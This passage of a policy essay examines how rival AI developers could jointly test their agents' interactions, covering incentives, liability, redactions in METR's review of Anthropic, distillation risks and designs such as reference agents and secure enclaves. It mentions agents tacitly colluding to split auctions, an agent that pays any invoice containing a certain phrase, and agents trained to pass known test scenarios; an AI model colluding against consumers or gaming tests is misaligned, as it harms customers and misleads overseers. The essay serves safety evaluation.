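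Somebody therefore has to wait, and lose sales by waiting. If the lost sales cost a developer 3, its total cost of joining rises from 4 to 7. With two developers, each then needs to be 70 per cent sure that the other will join, and with six, about 93 per cent sure of each of the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: a preference for earlier profits, the fact that others bear some of the danger, and the contest with rivals. Agreeing on a common test date would mainly address the contest, because no developer would lose ground to a rival that did not wait, but the other two reasons to hurry would largely remain.

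Frequent releases also shorten the useful life of the results. A developer that released a new model every two weeks, for example, could finish a two-week test just as its next model arrived. If new versions halve the value of the results, b falls from 10 to 5, and even with only two developers, each must be 80 per cent sure that the other will take part.

Joining a shared test is also harder for small developers, because preparing an agent for it takes about the same engineering work whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. Anthropic's policy acknowledges a similar problem with safety reports and recommends that whoever decides which developers must provide them try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. But excusing small developers from a shared test would mean their agents weren't tested with everyone else's. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to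 Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that companies pool computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller labs. Larger developers have some reason to agree, because their customers' agents will also interact with small developers' agents.

### Who pays when two agents fail together

When the shop ships a washing machine that nobody ordered, each side can blame the other agent's reading of "authorised". Reid and colleagues expect disputes like this, in which each organisation claims that its own agent acted correctly. The evidence may not settle them, because each organisation's records cover only its own side. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signing prevents a participant from later disowning its account, though it does not prove that the recorded actions happened.

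Unclear responsibility weakens the incentive to look for such failures. Suppose a recurring failure between two developers' agents costs them 100 in total, and either developer could prevent it by spending 60. If each expects to bear half the loss, neither will spend 60 to save 50, even though the fix would leave them 40 better off together. They could share the expense, but first they have to discover the fault and agree that it concerns them both. A joint test could reveal that one agent is plainly at fault, and a developer that suspects its own agent may prefer to leave responsibility unclear.

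Customers and other outsiders may also bear part of the loss. If they bear 40 of the 100, each developer bears only 30, and even a repair costing 35 is not worth making alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Failures between two companies' agents are particularly hard to trace.

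When agents collude to keep prices high, the companies that deploy them usually gain and consumers pay, as Reid and colleagues point out. A developer that found and corrected this behaviour would reduce its own customers' profits. The value of joining, b, could then be negative, and the test would be unattractive however much the developer trusted the others. This problem is harder than assurance, and it is the one that voluntary joint testing is least likely to solve.

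### What can make joining pay

Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to cooperate. Customers will pay more for safer products if they can tell which ones are safer, and unsafe products damage a company's reputation. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries, mainly because customers find it hard to judge how safe a system is. A bank choosing an agent for its help desk can judge this more easily than a household can, since it can ask for test results before signing a contract. In the version of the game with published results, joining is worth 6 and staying out is worth 7, so any extra revenue above 1 that goes only to participants would make joining the better choice.

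Pressure for joint testing may come more from deployers, such as retailers and banks, than from developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a language-model provider that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not capture the full value of its safety work. If joint testing follows the same pattern, deployers will want it more than developers do and may have to make it a condition of buying.

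Concern for reputation is less certain to help. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies want evaluations that show their systems are safe, but that failing one can harm a company's reputation. This gives them a reason to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. If several developers design a test together, an easy one might be the only kind they all accept. A host that sets the scenarios itself would reduce this risk, though it might also deter developers that expect to do badly.

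Liability could have a stronger effect. Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not abandon safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of failure. Many legal systems also allow an injured person to recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. If courts applied that rule to the mix-up that costs 100, each developer would have to plan for possibly paying all of it, and a repair costing 60 would look much more attractive.

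Repeating the tests can also make joining the better choice. Suppose the results are public and the other five developers stop testing once somebody free-rides. The free-rider gets 7 once and nothing afterwards, while a developer that keeps joining gets 6 every time. Joining is then better if each future test counts for more than a seventh as much as the one before it. The threat to stop testing is weak, however, because the five would give up 6 per test to punish the sixth. Excluding only the free-rider would not work, since it could still read the published results.

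Developers must also notice a breach in time to punish it. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A developer could enter an old agent in the joint test while preparing a better one in private, and the others would find out only when the new agent went on sale.

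Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up to each other gradually, so that none gains much by cheating at any one step. Joint tests could start with agents already on sale, where a developer has little left to reveal. If c is 1 for these tests, two developers need to be only 10 per cent sure of each other. By the time they consider testing unreleased agents, where c may be 4 or more, each will know whether the other took part, followed the rules and kept the results confidential.

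## What a shared test would reveal to competitors

In the example of the six developers, each developer lost 4 by joining a shared test, through exposure to competitors. The real loss could be higher or lower, depending on what a developer has to reveal. In a joint interaction test, every agent has to run and exchange messages with the others, but developers can still keep private much of what they guard most closely.

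| Information | Who could exploit it | How long it stays sensitive | Whether a joint test needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model's existence and release date | Rivals planning their own launches | Until the announcement | The host must know when the agent is ready |
| Capabilities and weaknesses | Rivals, and attackers in the case of weaknesses | Capabilities until release, weaknesses until repair | Yes, those that the test measures |
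| Model weights | Rivals, thieves, anyone who wants the model without its safeguards | Possibly years, until equally good models are freely available | No |
| System instructions and surrounding software | Counterparties, and rivals with similar products | As long as the product uses them | They must be running, but nobody else has to read them |
| Written reasoning | Rivals training models, attackers studying refusals | Until better reasoning is easy to obtain elsewhere | Only to find the cause of a failure |
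| Safeguard design | Attackers | As long as any product uses the design | Safeguards must be on, but their design can stay secret |
| Private test sets | Developers that would train on them | As long as anyone uses the test | Yes, because agents must read each scenario |

Entering an unreleased agent in a shared test can reveal when it will launch. In the earlier scheduling example, each developer released a model every 13 weeks and had a nearly finished version for the last four weeks of each cycle. A rival that knew only this schedule would expect the next launch at any time in the next 13 weeks. If it learns that the developer has entered an unreleased agent, it knows the launch is at most four weeks away and can cut its prices or rush out its own product. Sharing such dates may also raise problems under competition law. A host could make the timing harder to infer by using code names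 and including agents that are already on sale. Developers can also discuss a model without naming it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the dangers its models pose, refers to one of them as "Model 2".

Keeping a capability secret loses most of its commercial value on release day, when anyone can buy access and measure the capability. A joint test before then reveals some of what it can do. If company B's shop agent records every offer that company A's new agent makes, B learns how hard A's agent bargains a few weeks before release. A weakness can stay sensitive for much longer, until somebody repairs it.

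Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and try to remove its safeguards. A joint test doesn't need copies, because the agent can take part over a connection to its developer's own servers, as it does for ordinary customers. Giving copies to a host would create one more place to steal them from, and attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regarded both incidents as near-misses.

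Customers may have more to gain than rival developers from seeing an agent's system instructions. If a shop lists a washing machine at $600 and has told its agent to accept no less than $480, a buyer who learns this can have their own agent hold out for $480 every time. A test can use an invented minimum, as long as the agent gets the same kind of instruction as in real use. The test report still has to describe each agent's goal in general terms, because results would mean little without the goals. The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues showed that changing one seller's goal can greatly alter the outcome.

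Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the washing machine mix-up, the shop agent's reasoning would probably show that it took "authorised" to mean a final order. But company B can read that reasoning itself and share only the cause, in one sentence. Evaluators have also published findings without releasing the full record. According to Sato, the material METR left out of its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

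Private tests may be the hardest item to protect. An agent has to read a scenario to act in it, and its developer's servers normally receive whatever the agent reads. Suppose a spending limit drops halfway through a negotiation in one scenario. A developer that has seen this scenario can train its agent to pass it without teaching the agent to check limits in general. The host therefore needs fresh scenarios for every round, or a technical arrangement that stops developers from seeing them.

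### Distillation and the value of transcripts

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs so as to copy its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of prompts and records the answers. It then adjusts its own model (the student) so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt x and a recorded answer made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, training reduces this quantity:

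loss = −[log P(y₁ given x) + log P(y₂ given x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ given x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

The loss depends on the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next word. If the student gave that word a 10 per cent chance, it adds about 2.3 to the loss; if 90 per cent, about 0.1. Over many examples, the student learns to continue a text much as the teacher would, and the copier never needs the teacher's weights.

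Developers often distil their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) lists authorised uses such as making a smaller version of a flagship model or adapting one to the life sciences. The Forum is concerned about malicious actors, who can copy a model's core capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. These measures can be lost because some are separate programs that screen requests and so leave little trace in the answers, and because a copier can delete every refusal from the training data.

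How much this copying costs is uncertain, but the companies take it seriously enough to cooperate. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect it, and that US authorities put the lost revenue at billions of dollars a year. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judges current defences insufficient and notes that a bill against the practice passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April. LawAI questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

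Transcripts of agents at work make especially good training material. A full transcript contains the goal, the agent's plan at each step, its tool calls and their results, and how the task ended. The public web has few such records. A test also scores each run, so a rival could train only on the successful ones.

In the earlier count of 18 agents from six developers, each agent had 15 counterparties from other companies. With 300 runs per pairing and, say, 20 steps per run, the test would record 90,000 steps by each agent in a single scenario. Stanford's Alpaca, which The Decoder calls one of the first demonstrations of distillation, learned from 52,000 much simpler examples.

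But a counterparty doesn't see most of this. The shop's agent receives the buyer's messages but not the buyer's plans or tool calls. A rival can also collect messages from any agent already on sale by paying for access, so the test adds only an early look at unreleased agents. The distillation risk becomes serious when the host gives every participant the complete logs. A host might reserve those logs for participants to discourage free-riding, but it would do better to reward them with something harder to train on, such as a diagnosis of each failure involving their own agent.

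### What the terms of service allow

Contracts offer some protection against copying. In 2025 OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model, and Google's terms for developers using Gemini had a similar clause.

These clauses target training and product development, not safety testing. Anthropic made roughly this distinction in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms but said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The distinction is less clear after the test. If company A retrains its agent on records of its failures against company B's agent, A has arguably used B's output to improve a competing product. Participants in a shared test would therefore want written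 permission to use the records to fix their agents, as well as permission to run the test.

### Commercial advantage, security and embarrassment

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information on computing power or training. Companies also have an obvious reason to withhold information that would embarrass them, though they seldom admit it.

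A joint test might turn up three facts about company A's new agent. It bargains far better than its predecessor, and it pays any invoice that contains a certain phrase. It also forgets the customer's budget in one run out of ten, although A has been advertising it as reliable. Rivals could use the first fact until the agent goes on sale, and thieves could use the second until A fixes the fault. The third mainly interests customers. But A could call all three "commercially sensitive", and a reader who sees only blacked-out lines would have no way to object.

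An outsider can still learn something about why A is withholding information by asking when it will stop being harmful. If the worry is commercial, A should be willing to publish after the release, and if the worry is security, after the repair. If A only wants to avoid embarrassment, there is no such date. It also helps to ask who may read the material in the meantime. A regulator doesn't build competing agents, so commercial harm is a weaker reason to withhold something from a regulator than from the public, though it could still leak.

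A company's other disclosures can also help show why it redacts. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report, which also downgraded the company's verdict from February. A company that redacted mainly to save face would surely have redacted these first. This is limited evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a company can disclose one problem while hiding another.

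The best check on redactions is a reviewer who has read both the full and public versions of a report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the unredacted text from Anthropic and discussed the redactions in the public version. But a reviewer with access may not assess whether the omissions are justified. Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not examined whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

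### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most instructive recent case. It examines how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from using AI to do the research. It shows how a developer behaves when an outsider gets close to its secrets, although it did not involve agents from different companies.

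According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

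METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said the removed passages contained confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work.

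That reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. Helping rivals move faster would hurt Anthropic's business and work against the industry-wide slowdown that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Readers could still learn a fair amount from the redacted report. It gives a benchmark analysis in which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. This is decent public evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence that it doubled. Readers depend almost entirely on METR's judgment about how much of the speedup was due to AI, and even more on its judgment about whether the acceleration will continue. *Anthropic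 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers found no bottlenecks holding Anthropic back, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it would have let other people debate them.

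There are reasons to trust METR here. It took no payment from Anthropic and controlled its own conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also has a record of criticising Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. It also found that a survey summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that nobody could have spotted from the conclusions alone, without the underlying responses. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

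The published findings suggest that hiding embarrassing material was not Anthropic's main aim. Anthropic let METR report a doubling of speed within weeks of Amodei's call for a slowdown. It also let METR publish its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

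The August report is harder to defend. Brinsa compares its public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether the factor exceeded 2 would hardly help a rival build a better model. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for leaving that doubt out of the public version, though careless simplification could explain the omission as well as embarrassment could.

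Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders cannot judge this decision, because rivals would like to know that division, but a company that stresses safety might also not want the public to know it.

A better test of Anthropic's motive is under way in Britain. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of accelerating other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Rivals would see a confidential copy only if it leaked,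 so Anthropic would need another reason to refuse again, such as doubt that the committee could keep it secret.

The categories that Anthropic redacted are mostly about how it trains models and how fast they improve, and a joint test of how agents treat each other in a shop doesn't require that information. METR also ran a pilot with four developers on the dangers of agents used inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Two assessments are too few to prove a pattern, but it would make sense for developers to be more relaxed about revealing how an agent behaves than how they built it.

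### Keeping safety research private

When a company withholds safety research, other people lose money and time. If six developers each spend 60 to discover that agents misread "authorised", they spend 360 in total, 300 of it on repeating the same work. Meanwhile, their customers keep receiving machines they never ordered. Brinsa argues that oversight succeeds or fails in the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure, and that faster progress makes each month of delay matter more. If a company is improving its models twice as fast, a six-month delay now hides as much progress as a year's delay used to.

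Anthropic argues that some disclosures are themselves harmful. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Mowshowitz, who thinks the situation is dangerous, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He adds that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Disclosure is a serious concern for joint tests too, because a rule that everything must be published could keep developers away and leave the host with nothing to publish.

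Much of the disagreement is about whether a safety finding can be separated from knowledge that helps a competitor. This was difficult in METR's case, because the best evidence of faster research is a detailed account of what made it faster. The separation is often easy for interaction failures. For example, an agreed definition of "authorised" doesn't help anyone train a stronger model, so a developer would struggle to give a commercial reason for keeping it private.

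Participants should delay publishing failures that attackers can exploit, but not keep them secret permanently. Software companies and security researchers routinely withhold news of a flaw, often for 90 days, to give the maker time to repair it. A flaw in how two agents interact may need repairs at two companies. If company A finishes in two weeks and company B in ten, publishing as soon as A is ready leaves B's customers exposed for eight weeks. Waiting indefinitely for B would let the slowest developer suppress the finding, so the participants should agree on a deadline before the test begins, when none of them knows whose agent will be at fault.

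## Ways to test agents together without handing over secrets

Developers can test how their agents interact in four ways while keeping most of their secrets from competitors. A developer can test its agent against imitations of a rival's agent, or against reference agents that a regulator has published. It can also connect its agent to a neutral host that runs the test and reports only agreed measures, or run the agent on hardware that hides it from everyone. Only the last two methods use the rival's real agent, and they take more organising.

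### Two purchasing agents at an auction

Suppose companies A and B have each built a purchasing agent that they haven't released. Two appliance shops will bid for a manufacturer's surplus washing machines, one using A's agent and the other using B's. Every week the manufacturer sells two lots by sealed bid, and the highest bidder for each lot pays what it bid. Each lot is worth 100 to either shop, and the manufacturer accepts nothing below 60. If both agents compete for both lots, they push each price close to 100. If the agents bid on different lots, both lots sell for 60, and each shop gains 40 a week at the manufacturer's expense.

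A tester can place any pair of agents between these outcomes, ignoring lots that don't sell:

collusion score = (100 − average price) ÷ (100 − 60)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the agents have divided the auction completely.

Each agent has a habit that its developer hasn't noticed. After several weeks without profit, A's agent starts bidding only for the first lot, and B's only for the second. Both lower their bids after winning and raise them after losing. When the two meet, each soon has a lot to itself, prices fall to 60, and the score reaches 1. The agents never exchange a message. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues saw sellers' agents divide a market in a similar way.

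### Imitating the other company's agent

In the first design, A uses its guesses about B to build stand-ins for B's agent, runs its own agent against each of them many times in a mock auction, and computes the score. B learns nothing, not even that A ran a test.

The easiest stand-in is another copy of A's agent. Both copies abandon the second lot, which goes unsold, and bid against each other for the first, which sells for nearly 100. The score is 0, so A's agent passes. An engineer might wonder about the unsold lot, but it looks like clumsy bidding rather than collusion.

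Reid and colleagues recommend simulating a range of plausible counterparties, and warn that the results depend strongly on assumptions about how other organisations build and configure their agents. Variety helps a lot in this auction. A can write one simple script that bids for both lots, one that bids only for the first, and one that bids only for the second. The last script leaves the first lot to A's agent, and the score rises to 1, so A finds the fault without B's help. Even with ten lots, a rival's agent could choose only 1,024 different combinations, and A could script them all.

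Scripts work less well when the other agent reacts to its opponent. Suppose B's agent concedes one lot only after its opponent has conceded a lot three weeks in a row. A would have to think of that rule before writing a script for it. The stand-in also needs the right goal, since a stand-in built to be helpful may never collude or bargain deceptively.

### Published reference agents

Developers would have less to guess if they all tested against the same agents. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, study a scheme in which a regulator publishes a set of reference agents, called the seed. Each developer tests its own agent against the seed, without contacting other developers. The aim is to guarantee that all agents that pass can safely operate together, even though they have never interacted.

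Somebody first has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a collision between two robots or, in the auction, a lot that sells for less than 90. A set of agents is compatible if no combination of its members, including several copies of the same one, can produce an unacceptable outcome. If chance plays a part, the test can treat an outcome as possible when its likelihood is above a chosen threshold.

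Passing against the seed isn't enough to guarantee this. Li and colleagues give the example of points on a plane that must all lie within a distance δ of one another. Two points on opposite sides of a seed point can each be δ away from it, and so pass, but they are 2δ apart. The auction has the same problem. Let the seed be a single reference agent, R, that bids 99 for both lots every week. A's and B's agents each pass against R because it keeps both prices high, but together they still buy both lots for 60.

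Li and colleagues therefore want tests to admit only "future-proof" agents. An agent is future-proof if it can join any compatible set that contains the seed and leave the set compatible. Suppose a third developer's agent, C, always bids close to 100 for both lots. Call a compatible set maximal if no further agent can join it. Two maximal sets contain R: {R, C, A} and {R, C, B}. Writing F₀ for the seed:

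agents that pass against the seed: S(F₀) = all members of either set = {R, A, B, C}

future-proof agents: FP(F₀) = members of both sets = {R, C}

In general, the agents that pass against a seed are those in at least one maximal set containing the seed, and the future-proof agents are those in every such set.

A larger seed can therefore admit more future-proof agents. If the regulator publishes A's agent alongside R, only {R, C, A} remains. A's agent becomes future-proof, and B's fails against the seed. The regulator has in effect chosen a convention, much as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on. This could be awkward among competitors, because a seed drawn from agents already on sale would favour their developers' habits over a newcomer's.

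A developer can't work out the future-proof set directly because it doesn't know what everyone else is building. It sees only what happens when its own agent is run with the seed. If two agents produce the same outcomes in every such experiment, the test has to pass both or fail both. Suppose the auction test records only whether prices were acceptable, so agents A, B and C all give the same result when run with R. To reject A and B, the test must also reject C, which would never have caused trouble.

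Li and colleagues call the future-proof agents that a test rejects its testing loss, L. For any test that admits only future-proof agents, they prove this lower bound:

L ⊇ FP(F₀) \ Sep(F₀)

Sep(F₀) is the set of separable agents, which are the future-proof agents whose lookalikes are all future-proof too. By the formula, the test must reject at least the future-proof agents that are not separable. When the auction test records only whether prices were acceptable, no agent is separable, so the loss is {R, C}, every agent the test should admit. If the test also records which lots each agent bid for, C no longer looks like A or B. The bound is then empty, so a test with no loss is possible, though someone still has to design it.

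How much a seed can reveal varies widely. In one of Li and colleagues' case studies, cars with different braking rates and reaction delays follow one another down a lane. The smallest gap between the cars reveals both properties, so any seed allows a test without loss. The other case study simulates a warehouse with 256 kinds of robot, which differ only in which nearby squares they check before stopping for another robot. Only 38 kinds could work safely alongside copies of themselves. Those 38 formed 96 maximal compatible sets, most of them pairs and none with more than five members. Every robot that yields only to the left is incompatible with every robot that yields only to the right. Testing an agent only with its own copies can therefore miss unsafe combinations, although these robots are far simpler than language models.

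Nobody can list everything a language-model agent might do, and Li and colleagues write that computing the separable set is intractable in general. They leave the choice of seed to future work. Developers could also train their agents to behave well specifically with the published seed, and a regulator that lets developers run the tests themselves has to trust the results they report. The approach looks most useful where there is an agreed right answer. For example, a reference shop agent that interprets "authorised" in the agreed way would expose any buyer's agent that interprets it differently, and the developer of the buyer's agent would have to disclose almost nothing.

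### A host that connects the agents

To find out how A's and B's agents treat each other, someone has to run them together. A neutral host, perhaps an industry body or a government institute, can do this while both agents stay on their developers' servers. The host writes the auction and the scoring rules, and both developers agree in advance on what it will report. Each developer then connects its agent under a code name. In each simulated week, the host describes the lots to both agents, collects their bids and announces the winners. After enough repeats, it releases the score.

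Much of the technology already exists. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later, lets one agent give another a task over the internet. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes the protocol's principle of "opaque execution", under which agents exchange data without exposing their reasoning, memory or tools. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) uses A2A to test programming agents that can run on separate machines or behind a company's firewall. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that developers can connect an agent to A2A once and then enter it in many tests. That would particularly help small companies.

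Existing arenas also show what a host can do without seeing inside an agent. In *CoArena* (2026), two agents carry out the same computer task separately and a user chooses the better result. The host sees only the actions and the finished work, whether a single model or a team of agents produced them. The agents don't interact there, but in Kaggle's Game Arena language models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open platform to which the organisers can keep adding games. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose own models compete there, so a similar test of unreleased agents might need a more neutral owner.

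The arena's size suggests that running many pairings is practical. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports 147,015 episodes of play among 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, across ten games. An adaptive scheduler needed at least 53 per cent fewer episodes than running a fixed number per pairing. Safety testers should be careful about cutting episodes this way, because a few games may be enough to show which of two models plays better, but finding rare failures takes hundreds of runs.

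In the auction, the host finds a score near 0 when each agent plays a copy of itself and near 1 when A's agent plays B's. The host can tell both developers the score, and tell A privately that its agent stopped bidding for the second lot in the sixth week. A can then start fixing its agent without seeing the full records of B's agent.

This design still leaves four gaps:

- A's servers still receive the host's private scenarios. Google has long used contracts and promises not to log prompts to protect outside evaluators' questions, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Those measures depend on the developer keeping its word and making no mistakes.
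- If the auction announces the winning bids, A can record how B's agent bids. The host could hide them, but agents that would see bids in the real market may behave differently when they can't.
- The host cannot tell what is on the other end of the connection. A could enter an older agent, or have an employee correct the bids.
- The host holds every bid from both companies, so a thief or a careless employee there could expose both.

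### Running the agents in sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even while programs run in it, so the computer's owner cannot read them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how outsiders can trust one. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign statements. As the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of every layer of software it loads and signs the list, a step called attestation. Participants compare these fingerprints with those of software they have inspected, and send their encrypted data only if everything matches. Someone could then read the data only if the cloud company and the chip maker conspired, or if an attacker found a flaw in the hardware or software, and researchers have found such flaws before.

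In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two evaluations that used this method on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own prompts about harmful content. The model processed the prompts inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the coordinating software, PySyft.

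Adapted to the auction, the procedure would run as follows:

1. A, B and the host agree on the scoring rules and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This party can switch it off but cannot look inside.
3. A and B use dummy versions of each other's agents to check that their software fits together.
4. Everyone checks the attestation. A and B then upload their agents, and the host uploads its scenarios.
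5. Each party reviews and approves the code that will run.
6. The enclave runs the auctions, releases the score and shuts down.

Neither developer sees the other's bids or the host's scenarios, and the host sees no bids. But developer A cannot see what its own agent did either. The parties need to agree in advance on what diagnostic information may leave the enclave, such as the week in which each agent stopped bidding for a lot. Otherwise A learns that its agent colludes but has little idea how to fix it.

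The Google pilots each involved one model and one evaluator's prompts, so they don't show that two rivals would put unreleased agents into the same enclave. Reviewing the code would also be harder with agents, because the software around an agent is itself a secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company black out parts of its code if the hidden parts can only call functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The pilot did not fully achieve this, because replacing Gemini's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. Nobody could inspect or restrict all the code, but AVERI accepted the arrangement. Google's own services also verified the attestation, and a competitor with an unreleased model at stake would probably ask for a different cloud or an independent verifier.

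Speed used to be a serious obstacle. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in enclaves on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On a graphics chip without an enclave, a more precise version of the same model produced 202 tokens per second, at $0.12 per 100,000. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and the slower processors accounted for most of the remaining difference.

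Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which Trask and colleagues say add under 5 per cent to the computing needed. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a far larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. Protection on eight Nvidia H200 chips slowed the model by about 7 per cent in normal use, and by 33 per cent with a tool that records its internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma found that most of the 33 per cent slowdown came from how the tool makes the model run. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, so they have an interest in good results, but they published the timings.

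The largest models may need many machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy report from one protected chip may tell auditors too little about a model spread across many. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected machines as their next step. Reaching agreement also takes time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, in which a tiny public model answered five rows of test data. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the data and computing the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. In the 2026 pilot, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

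Sealed hardware also makes some tests less realistic. An enclave that must not send data out cannot let an agent browse the web or use a real payment service, so the host has to build imitations inside it. This is easy when the test is a sealed-bid auction, but much harder when the agents work mainly on other companies' websites.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip maker with the secrets. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. The host could encrypt each auction scenario and have A's servers run the agent on it. Only the host could decrypt the bid, and A's weights would never leave A's machines.

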